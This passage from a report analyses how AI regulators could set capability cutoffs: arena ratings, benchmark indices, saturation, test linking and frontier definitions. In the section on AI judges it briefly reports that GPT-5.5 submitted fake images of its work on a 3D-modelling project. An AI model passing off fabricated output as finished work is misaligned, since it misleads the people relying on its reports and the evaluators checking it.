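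Even with a fair sample, using one rating for every comparison would be a problem. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' ratings predicted. They attribute this to voters comparing similar models on the few details that differ. If the factor applies to the logarithm of the odds, a predicted win rate of 64% becomes about 69%. A new version of the reference model could therefore beat it more often than an unrelated model with the same rating would.

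### One scale from many benchmarks

Item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing, can build ratings without voting. It estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, from a record of who answered which questions correctly. Unlike rating with a written rubric, it bases difficulty entirely on these results.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to whole benchmarks. Their work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI keeps up to date. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

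score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 (capability 1.60) and 93% for GPT-5 (2.65).

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but they overlap enough to compare models that have no benchmark in common. A model from 2021 and one from 2025 may have been scored on entirely different benchmarks, while models from the years between were scored on some of each. Testing specialists call this linking, with models here serving as the shared test-takers.

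Like Arena ratings, these capabilities have no natural zero. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same. The size of a unit is also arbitrary, since doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every steepness doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues therefore fix both the difficulty and the steepness of WinoGrande.

The published index uses two models as anchors instead, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rule that used such a scale would have to specify the exact version of each anchor model. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.97 for the October version. With these estimates, GPT-4 would score 125 if the June version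 were the lower anchor and 119 if the October version were.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that combining so many benchmarks produces an index that does not correspond to anything outside itself. An index value of 140 is halfway between the scores of two models, but a legislator cannot look up what a model at that level can do. Ho and colleagues suggest converting capability scores into METR's time horizons, and the two measures match fairly well (R² = 0.85). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their conversion gives about 37 minutes, while METR measured about 50.

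The index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge a probable bias towards mathematics and reasoning. Because they use each benchmark's average score rather than the results on individual questions, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. However, the choice of benchmarks may not affect the ranking much. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

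### Whether one number is enough

Hobbhahn et al. and Ho et al. both assume that a single number can represent a model's capability. Psychologists have argued about a similar assumption since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. In people, the first principal component of a set of mental tests usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in scores.

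Language models have a general factor too. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one that accounted for about 66% of the differences among 591 models. In the Commission study, it accounted for 69% of the differences among 33 models, so the formula there leaves out the other 31%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the factor stayed equally strong as models changed. He grouped models by release date and used four benchmarks to calculate the first component for each group.

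| Released | Models | Share explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that models improved at everything together while developers were mainly making them larger, and began to specialise when some developers trained them to reason at length. This is plausible, but the last group is far too small to show it. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few models. Krakauer says that the data cannot confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% comes from somewhat larger groups, but these are still small.

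Part of the general factor is progress over time. Later models are better than early ones at most things, so any two benchmarks will appear related in a sample that covers several years. In a set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the differences, and 77% after Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The factor is still strong enough to make a single score a reasonable summary for most models.

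A single score is least reliable for specialised models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected for their capabilities on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. In Krakauer's data, once he removed the general factor, models that were relatively good at hard science questions tended to be relatively bad at simple arithmetic problems. This weakness is especially important for a generality cutoff, which is meant partly to separate broadly capable models from specialised ones. Setting a minimum score for each ability would help, as it would with demand levels.

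### A year behind the best

"Frontier" usually refers to the best current models, and two definitions turn it into a cutoff. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded body, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum uses this definition to decide which companies may join. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits for companies whose models or systems are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks.

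Brundage and colleagues consider their definition similar to the Forum's, with the main difference that theirs covers complete systems as well as models. But the two definitions can also give different results for the same model. Suppose the best widely deployed model scored 70 a year ago, while one company had an unreleased model that scored 85. A new model that scores 75 is at the frontier by the Forum's definition. By Brundage and colleagues' definition, it is more than a year behind if "state of the art" includes unreleased models.

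There is also more than one way to calculate a year's distance. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65 on the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 a year. A model one average year behind would score 2.10, so GPT-4.5, at 2.09, would just miss the cutoff. Another way is to use the best model of August 2024 as the cutoff. Among the examples Ho and colleagues list, this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, which GPT-4.5 easily beats. The methods disagree because progress that year was faster than average.

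Neither definition specifies how to combine benchmarks. If one model is better at programming and another at mathematics, someone has to decide whether either "outperforms" the other. A combined scale like the Epoch index would settle this, but the result would depend on which benchmarks it includes.

Brundage and colleagues admit that a time limit causes problems. For example, very few systems would qualify if progress slowed. At least for research and policy discussion, they still prefer it to limits on computing power or spending because it measures capability directly. They also argue that the most capable systems deserve particular attention because these systems are new and people understand them least.

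That is a good reason to audit the newest models, but it has little to do with generality. A model does not become less general when others overtake it. Both definitions also apply only to general-purpose models, so a regulator would need some other cutoff to identify them.

### A safety grade with a changing reference

AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, combines a reference system with a standard that rises over time (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). It measures safety, not competence, but a competence test could use the same design. Testers send a chatbot thousands of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and other AI models mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The chatbot's grade depends on how its percentage of unsafe answers compares with the reference system's.

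| Grade | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons sets the reference rate by taking the two safest models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and using the higher of their rates of unsafe answers. If the two models give unsafe answers to 1.5% and 2% of prompts, the reference rate is 2%. A chatbot with a rate of 1.6% has 0.8 times the reference rate and is graded Good. If safer small models later lower the reference rate to 0.8%, the same chatbot has twice the reference rate and is graded Fair.

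Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference system to improve, and they intend the standard to rise for everyone when it does. Their rule also ensures that at least two small, openly available models always earn a Good or better, so the standard never exceeds what a developer without huge resources can achieve. The top grade instead has a fixed pass mark of 0.1%, which does not depend on other models.

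Comparing models with a reference system also cancels some errors. Suppose the marking models report twice as many unsafe answers as there really are, for every chatbot. The ratios stay the same, so the four lower grades do not change, but a chatbot would have to get its true rate of unsafe answers down to 0.05% to reach the 0.1% mark.

Readers can easily mistake a relative grade for an absolute one. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a Good as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. Comparing models with each other supports only the first description. If all the small models were dangerous, the best of them would still get a Good. The grades also apply only to the conditions of the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned a Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but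 that every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards.

### Cost and precision

The main practical advantage of comparing models with each other is that nobody has to recruit people to take the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. By contrast, reliably checking whether a system reaches the 99th percentile of adults could require about 300 participants. Ho and colleagues mostly reused existing results, and their calculation takes a few seconds. Chatbot Arena does need people to vote, but they are volunteers.

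A rating or capability scale that compares models with each other can also rank systems that all score in the top human percentile, provided the tests are hard enough or the voters can tell which answer is better. This helps a regulator who wants to single out a few of the strongest models.

The order is less precise than the scores make it appear, though. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning only 53% of contests, and for the models that Singh and colleagues submitted, 20 points was about the margin of error. Ho and colleagues put the ten most capable models in their data within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of average progress. A cutoff inside such a group would separate models that users could hardly tell apart.

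## What saturated benchmarks do to each kind of score

Close scores are hardest to tell apart near the top of a test, where the best models miss few questions. This saturation can make one cutoff useless without affecting another on the same test.

### Why scores near the ceiling carry little information

GPQA-diamond, the set of hard science questions, has 198 questions. A model's score on it is partly luck, because another 198 questions of the same difficulty would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures the typical size of this luck:

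SE = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

where *s* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. At a score of 95%, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 points. At 97% it is 1.2 points, and for the gap between the two scores it is 2.0 points. Testers usually treat a gap as real only if it is about twice its standard error, so these models would have to be 4 points apart instead of 2.

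Comparing the models question by question helps only a little. One model gets about ten questions wrong and the other about six. Even if the second model's six errors are all among the first model's ten, the models differ on just four questions. If two equally good models differed on four questions, one of them would get all four right one time in eight.

Yet a small gap near the ceiling can reflect a large difference in ability. A model that scores 98% gives 49 right answers for each wrong one, and a model that scores 99% gives 99, so this one-point gain roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. Going from 90% to 95% also roughly doubles them, from 9 to 19. The two gains are 0.70 and 0.75 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A test needs about 210 questions for the gap between 90% and 95% to be statistically significant, but about 1,130 for the gap between 98% and 99%.

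The table shows what happens on a 198-question test when a model's odds of success double.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Standard error before | Gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As scores approach the ceiling, the standard error shrinks, but the gain shrinks faster. The same happens near zero, where a test is too hard to separate models.

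### Deciding that a test is saturated

Mislabelled questions, whose official answers are wrong, lower the real ceiling. If six of the 198 answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 97%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions written by experts. The official answer was wrong or physically impossible for 16 of them, so a perfect physicist would score about 84%. (The reviewers had picked questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole exam may be different.)

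In their study for the European Commission, Hobbhahn and colleagues count a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the ceiling. They would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for mislabelled questions. On a single run of a 198-question test with a 100% ceiling, each of the three models could miss at most one question for the benchmark to count as saturated. If six questions were mislabelled and the ceiling were lowered to 97%, each model would need at least 191 correct answers.

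This rule is so strict that the programming test HumanEval does not count as saturated, even though the three best models in the study's own data scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. But Hobbhahn and colleagues also thought it plausible that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 3.1-point gap between first and third has a standard error of 2.3 points, which supports their view.

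*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and near the ceiling, and as "stagnated" if they are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test of long professional tasks, is probably stagnated. Its six best models all completed between 41% and 46% of 122 tasks. Luck could easily produce differences that small, and each model left more than half the tasks unsolved.

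Akhtar and colleagues then rated 60 text benchmarks on an index from 0 to 1:

index = e<sup>−*R*²</sup>

where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. They found high saturation (0.7 or more) in 29 of the 60.

That count depends heavily on how the index calculates the standard error. To stop very large tests from dominating, it treats a test as having only √*n* questions, so 198 questions count as 14. If the first model scores 97% and the fifth 95%, the index is 0.93, which is rated very high. With all 198 questions counted, it would be 0.36, or moderate. When all questions were counted for every benchmark, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their ranking changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test can rate as highly saturated even when its top models all score only 45%.

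Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of the same age. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

The newest models can reach the ceiling of very hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous leading model for such work scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. OpenAI describes the tests as saturated, but one model at the ceiling would not satisfy the three-model rule, and such a test may still separate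 all the other models.

### Where each kind of score runs out

A human percentile stops at 100 once a model beats everyone in the sample. If the best of 300 people scores 88%, a model that scores 90% and one that scores 97% both get a percentile of 100, even though the test separates them. On a test so easy that 5% of people get full marks, a perfect model outperforms only the other 95%, so no model can reach the 99th percentile.

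The four-benchmark formula of Hobbhahn and colleagues cannot give a score above 4.90. A model that scored 97% on all four tests would get 4.60. Models scoring between 97% and 100% on every test could therefore differ by at most 0.30 points, slightly less than the gap between the top two models in the study (3.11 and 2.79).

A capability scale fitted to many benchmarks, like the one behind the Epoch index, has no maximum, but it becomes very imprecise when the benchmarks are too easy. Suppose a model gets two of 198 questions wrong. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 96.4% to 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as WinoGrande, this range covers 3.4 units of capability, more than three times the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For a model that got half the questions right, the range would be only about 0.6 units. The scale therefore needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

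A pass mark keeps its meaning, but once every leading model passes, it no longer shows which is better. Measures based on task difficulty also become imprecise when a benchmark has too few tasks that are hard enough for the model. For example, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from 6 to 98 hours.

Pairwise ratings have no ceiling, because a better model can always win more contests. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on real freelance projects, with both a rating and a percentage score. The rating of the human professionals' work is fixed at 1,000, and an AI system can go above that. The percentage is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, so it stops at 100.

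But a rating's reliability depends on how well the judges can tell which answer is better. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes a test of office work, AA-Briefcase, on which Claude Opus 5.5 has a rating of 1,800 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1,785. If the scale works like Chatbot Arena's, Opus should win 52% of their contests, so judges have almost no consistent preference. Fable still meets the tasks' written requirements more often.

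Replacing human judges with AI ones makes the problem worse. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Remote Labor Index, adjusted AI judges to agree with people about older models and then had them assess newer ones. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the judges put GPT-5.5's success rate at nearly three times its real value and Opus 4.8's at about two and a half times, though they still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shape. A rating cutoff for very capable systems therefore needs judges who can check work this way.

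### Cutoffs far from the ceiling

Saturation damages a cutoff only if the cutoff is near the maximum score. Romero and colleagues put the average score of human experts on GPQA-diamond at about 70%. A regulator who used 70% as the cutoff would not need to distinguish a model that scores 95% from one that scores 97%, because both are far above it. The test would also classify weaker models as well as it did before stronger ones reached the maximum. A model with a true success rate of 60%, for example, would still almost never pass by luck.

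If the cutoff were 97%, or 192 right answers, luck would matter much more. A model with a true success rate of 95% would pass about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 97% would fail about 38% of the time. The gap between these models is fairly large in terms of odds, but 198 questions are too few to measure it.

The position of a cutoff therefore matters more than the kind of score it uses. GPT-4o's 0.99 on the four-benchmark formula corresponds to a weighted average of about 61%, which is below the range that saturation distorts. If a regulator chose a reference model that scored 97% on every test, the same formula would put the cutoff inside that range. A frontier-relative cutoff such as "within two points of the best model" gets there automatically because it rises with the best score.

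Every leading model passes a cutoff at the level of the average expert. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the rule. A law that puts basic duties on all general systems should cover all the leading models, and its test only has to separate them from narrow or weak ones. A law meant for a few exceptional models fails if 40 models pass. The EU category that Hobbhahn and colleagues studied is for the most advanced models, so their advice to phase out saturated benchmarks makes sense there. A regulator with a much lower cutoff could follow the same advice and spend money replacing a test that still worked.

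Akhtar and colleagues likewise consider saturation neither good nor bad in itself. It can mean that models have mastered a task, or that the test is too small or shallow to reveal the remaining differences between them.

A low cutoff can also fail because models may have seen the questions in training. Suppose a model can answer half of a test's questions but has also memorised the answers to a random half. It scores 75% and passes a cutoff of 70%. OpenAI was concerned that its model might have benefited from seeing past software vulnerabilities, so it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws found between June and August 2026. A regulator can likewise keep an old cutoff by writing new questions of the same difficulty.

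### Stricter marking on easy questions

An authority that wants a high cutoff needs a test on which the best scores are still below the maximum. Stricter marking can make room for this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses it with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that at least one of a panel of leading models had got wrong. They gave each question to four people without tools and kept it only if at least three answered correctly. Each kept question has three variants with changed details, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions. A model attempts every question six times, and they use these attempts to calculate its ordinary accuracy and the chance that it would get a whole family right on 16 attempts, four at each question.

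| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models score 96% to 98% on one attempt but average 86% when they have to be right on every attempt. Under the stricter requirement, the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4.

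Some of this widening is arithmetic, since requiring 16 successes magnifies any difference between models, including the part due to luck. But the stricter score separates the leaders better. The gap between the first and fifth models is 1.7 points on one attempt, about 1.5 times its standard error, and 11.9 points on all 16, about three times its standard error. The questions are therefore close to saturated when models are scored on one attempt, but not when they must succeed on all 16. A pass mark of 90% would admit 12 of the 18 models on one attempt and only GPT-6.2 Astra on all 16.

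The stricter score should not be compared with the human result, because individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly but were not asked to answer 16 times. A person with a 90.8% chance on each independent attempt would get a family entirely right only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster on particular questions, which would make the real figure higher, but these results don't show that leading models are less consistent than people.

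The human result, 90.8%, is also near the ceiling. Twelve models score above it on one attempt, but the margins of error for three of them include it. Saturation can therefore affect even a cutoff set at the average person's score when the test is easy.

A test's total score can saturate while models still have room to improve on one part of it. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on all 16 attempts for 98% of the mathematical and rule-following families but 90% of the visual ones. Claude Fable 5.2 did so for 83% and 62%. An authority could use such a test for longer by setting a separate cutoff for each part.

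### Harder tasks

The other way to leave room for higher scores is to use harder tasks. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The evaluators agree more than 94% of the time.

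In October 2025, the best system succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). The test was then too hard to separate systems well. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists GPT-5.2 at 2.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 1.25%, a difference of three projects that could easily be due to chance. Mazeika and colleagues had added the pairwise rating partly to detect progress that the percentage would miss.

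By July 2026, the best result was 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A 20-point gap is nearly five times its standard error, so the test now separates leading models very well.

Some of the rise comes from the test setup rather than the models. In the July tests, a second AI agent inspected the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

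Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best system's odds of success rose about 27-fold. Another rise of the same size would take its success rate from 41% to 95%. Progress may not continue at that rate, but a regulator who chose this test for a high cutoff should not expect it to have headroom for many years. Even full marks would not mean that AI could replace the professionals. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, unlike a whole job.

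### Linking a new test to the old one

When an authority replaces a test, it has to find where the old cutoff falls on the new one. Testers can do this linking in three ways:

- **Shared questions.** The new test includes some old questions. If all the leading models answer these correctly, the comparison has to come from weaker models or from people.
- **Shared people.** The same people take both tests. This works even when the old test is too easy for AI, as long as it is not too easy for them, but it is expensive.
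- **Shared models.** Testers run the same models on both tests. This is cheap, and a stored model does not learn or forget between tests.

In an invented example, two models take both the old test and the new one, and the old cutoff is 80%. Model A scores 70% on the old test and 40% on the new one, and model B scores 85% and 62%. Both models' odds of success fall by a factor of about 3.5. Dividing the old cutoff's odds of 4 to 1 by 3.5 gives 1.14 to 1, so the new cutoff is 53%.

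If both tests have 198 questions, luck in the four scores gives the new cutoff a standard error of about 4 points. Each later replacement adds its own error, but random errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of replacements. If the authority replaced its test every six months, the standard error would reach about 8 points after four replacements, or two years, and the cutoff could plausibly be 16 points too high or too low.

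Errors that always go in the same direction grow faster. Suppose the shared models have seen some of the old questions in training. Their old scores are too high, so the new test looks harder than it is and the authority sets the new cutoff too low. If each link lowers the cutoff by 4 points, it is 16 points too low after four links. Linking every new test directly to the original would avoid the chain, but models weak enough to be informative on the original might score close to zero on a much harder test.

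The choice between linking tests through people and linking them through models can also change the cutoff. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical questions and best on visual ones, while models did the opposite. Suppose a new test has more visual questions than the old one. An authority that linked the two tests through people's scores would judge the new one easier and raise the cutoff, while an authority that used models' scores would judge it harder and lower the cutoff.

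## Whether each cutoff stays fixed as models improve

If a regulator correctly links each new test to the old one, the cutoff stays fixed in the sense that it always requires the same capability. "Fixed" can also mean that a cutoff covers the same number of models each year, or that a model exactly at the cutoff always poses the same risk. As models improve, a cutoff that is fixed in one of these senses usually moves in the others.

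### The same capability, number or risk

In an invented example, developers release 20 models a year, with scores one point apart, and each year's scores are 10 points higher than the previous year's. Society's defences against misuse, such as fraud filters, also improve enough each year to offset three points of capability. The table gives the cutoff in each case, with the number of new models it covers in brackets.

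| What stays the same | Year 1 (scores 41 to 60) | Year 2 (51 to 70) | Year 3 (61 to 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 56 (5 models) | 56 (15) | 56 (20) |
| Number of models | 56 (5) | 66 (5) | 76 (5) |
| Risk | 56 (5) | 59 (12) | 62 (19) |

By year 3, the cutoff that keeps capability the same covers every new model. The cutoff that keeps the number the same exempts a model that scores 75, although the best model of year 1 scored only 60 and had to comply. The cutoff that keeps risk the same rises more slowly than the models' scores do, so it covers more of them each year. It might even have to fall if attackers learned to use AI faster than defenders did, because a model that scored 50 in year 3 could then be as dangerous as one that scored 56 in year 1.

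Some other industries fix the level of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites an American aviation standard from 1988, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. That limit can stay the same while engineers redesign the aircraft. Estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to use this way, so the paper recommends using a limit on risk to help choose a limit on capability, then relying mainly on the capability limit. Someone still has to check periodically whether that capability poses the same risk as before.

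### When a percentile works as a pass mark

A human percentile seems less stable than a pass mark because it depends on other people's results. But it can be equally stable if those results never change. The argument has four steps:

1. A table of people's results converts each percentile into a raw score, such as a number of right answers.
2. If the questions, the marking and the table all stay the same, each percentile always converts to the same raw score.
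3. A system's raw score depends on its own answers and on nobody else's.
4. A system therefore reaches the percentile exactly when it reaches that raw score, however much people or other models change later.

Suppose an authority gives 100 questions to 200 adults in 2026, and the adult ranked 180th from the bottom gets 72 right. A system needs 73 right answers to beat 180 of the 200, which puts it at the 90th percentile. "The 90th percentile of the 2026 sample" is then the same cutoff as "at least 73 right". If the authority tests another 200 adults in 2031 and a score of 73 beats only 170 of them, a system with that score would be at the 85th percentile of the new sample but would still meet the 2026 cutoff.

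The argument also applies to a reference model. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 on the four-benchmark formula works as a pass mark as long as the version of GPT-4o, the benchmarks, their weights and the test instructions stay the same. If the authority recalculated the weights from a newer set of models, GPT-4o's score would change.

This equivalence is limited to which systems pass. It doesn't turn 73 right answers into a description of what a system can do.

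Small differences in wording can determine whether a reference point stays fixed. A 2023 British government definition of frontier AI compared systems with "today's most advanced models". A 2024 version dropped the word "today's", which Koessler and colleagues take to mean that the frontier now moves as models improve.

A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a Californian AI bill that the governor later vetoed, tied its reference to a fixed year. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the draft covered models likely to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations "in 2024". But the first released model to pass that amount was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. So no model released in 2024 could have supplied the reference score, and someone would have had to estimate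 it.

### Replacing the test

The second step of the argument fails when the authority has to replace the test, for example because the questions have leaked. The authority then needs to know what the reference group or model would have scored on the new questions.

People can take a new test, but a new sample may be more or less able than the old one, for example because of the Flynn effect. The original participants could be retested, but they would be older. Unless the authority uses shared questions to correct for these differences, it is comparing systems with the newly tested group, and the percentile is no longer fixed.

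A stored model doesn't change, so it is a better reference as long as the authority can run it. If the developer withdraws the model and keeps no usable copy, nobody can run it on a new test. An authority could avoid this by choosing a model that anyone can download, or by requiring the developer to deposit a copy. LawAI, a legal research group, compares relative definitions of frontier AI to the approval of generic drugs, which American regulators judge by their similarity to a drug already on the market. A generic manufacturer can test for that similarity only if it can still get the original drug.

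The authority would also have to keep the reference model's tools and instructions. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) by 5 to 20. Some of these improvements are better ways of using a finished model. If GPT-4o took a new programming test with 2027 tools, it would probably score higher than with 2025 tools, which would raise the cutoff. If GPT-4o kept the old tools while new models used better ones, some models would pass because of their tools.

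### Five thought experiments

Suppose five models, A to E, score 85, 75, 65, 55 and 45. One rule covers every model that scores at least 60, the median for present-day adults. A second covers every model that scores at least 70. A third covers every model within 15 points of the best, which at first also means a score of at least 70.

| Change | Human median | Pass mark | Within 15 points of the best |
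|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| Every model gains 10 points overnight | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | A, B |
| Progress stops | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| D and E leave the market | A, B, C | A, B | A, B |
| A developer has a secret model that scores 97 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, or only A if the secret model counts |
| The human median rises to 70 with the help of AI | A, B | A, B | A, B |

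**Every model improves.** After the overnight gain, C scores 75, which is what B scored the day before. The frontier-relative rule covered B at that score but does not cover C. A rule that used a stored copy of the old B as its reference model would now cover C too. If the rule named only the product, and the developer had updated B, the cutoff would rise to 85 and the rule would not cover C.

**If progress stops**, none of the three cutoffs moves, but a cutoff that measures distance in time would. After a year, a rule for models "no more than a year behind" would cover only A, because the best score from a year earlier would equal the current best. If the other developers caught up with A instead, all three rules in the table would cover all five models. The number of models within a fixed distance of the best one can therefore change. Only a rule based on rank, such as "the top two", keeps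 that number constant.

Removing weak models from the pool affects only a rule that uses the whole pool. A rule for the top 40% of models covers A and B when the pool has five models, but only A when it has three. Such a rule would also be easy to abuse. A developer that released five very weak models would double the pool to ten and bring C and D under the rule.

If the best model is kept private, human medians and pass marks stay the same whether or not anyone else knows about it, although an authority would have to find and test the model to apply them to it. The frontier-relative cutoff would rise from 70 to 82 if the private model counted. B's developer could then be free of its duties and not know until a competitor published its results.

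Brundage and colleagues leave open whether unreleased models count. The Frontier Model Forum's definition avoids this uncertainty by comparing models only with others that have been widely deployed. An unreleased model can still qualify as a frontier model, but it cannot raise the standard for other models. As a result, the standard may be well behind the most capable models that exist.

Counting unreleased models would require access to them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. It also publishes figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well AI agents' actions are overseen and how it divides its computing power. These figures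 don't show how an unreleased model would score on a test of competence, but evaluators with enough access could find out.

**People improve by using AI.** The human cutoff rises only if the authority keeps testing new people and lets them use AI. C then no longer qualifies because the people it is compared with have improved. In November 2026, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. The company wants these limits to be able to loosen as human capabilities grow, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). If human capabilities included what people can do with AI, each better model could raise the limit for the next one.

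### A steady number of models

The best forecast of how many models each kind of cutoff would cover is for training compute, in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They compared fixed compute thresholds with one that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They projected the total compute available for AI (growing about fourfold a year), estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the 2017 to 2023 pattern.

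The table gives median forecasts for new models each year. Kumar and Manning publish running totals for the fixed thresholds, so the yearly figures in those columns are approximate differences between one year's median total and the next.

| Year | Within a factor of ten of the largest | Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 14 | 22 | 7 |
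| 2026 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| 2027 | 16 | 40 | 23 |
| 2028 | 15 | 48 | 34 |

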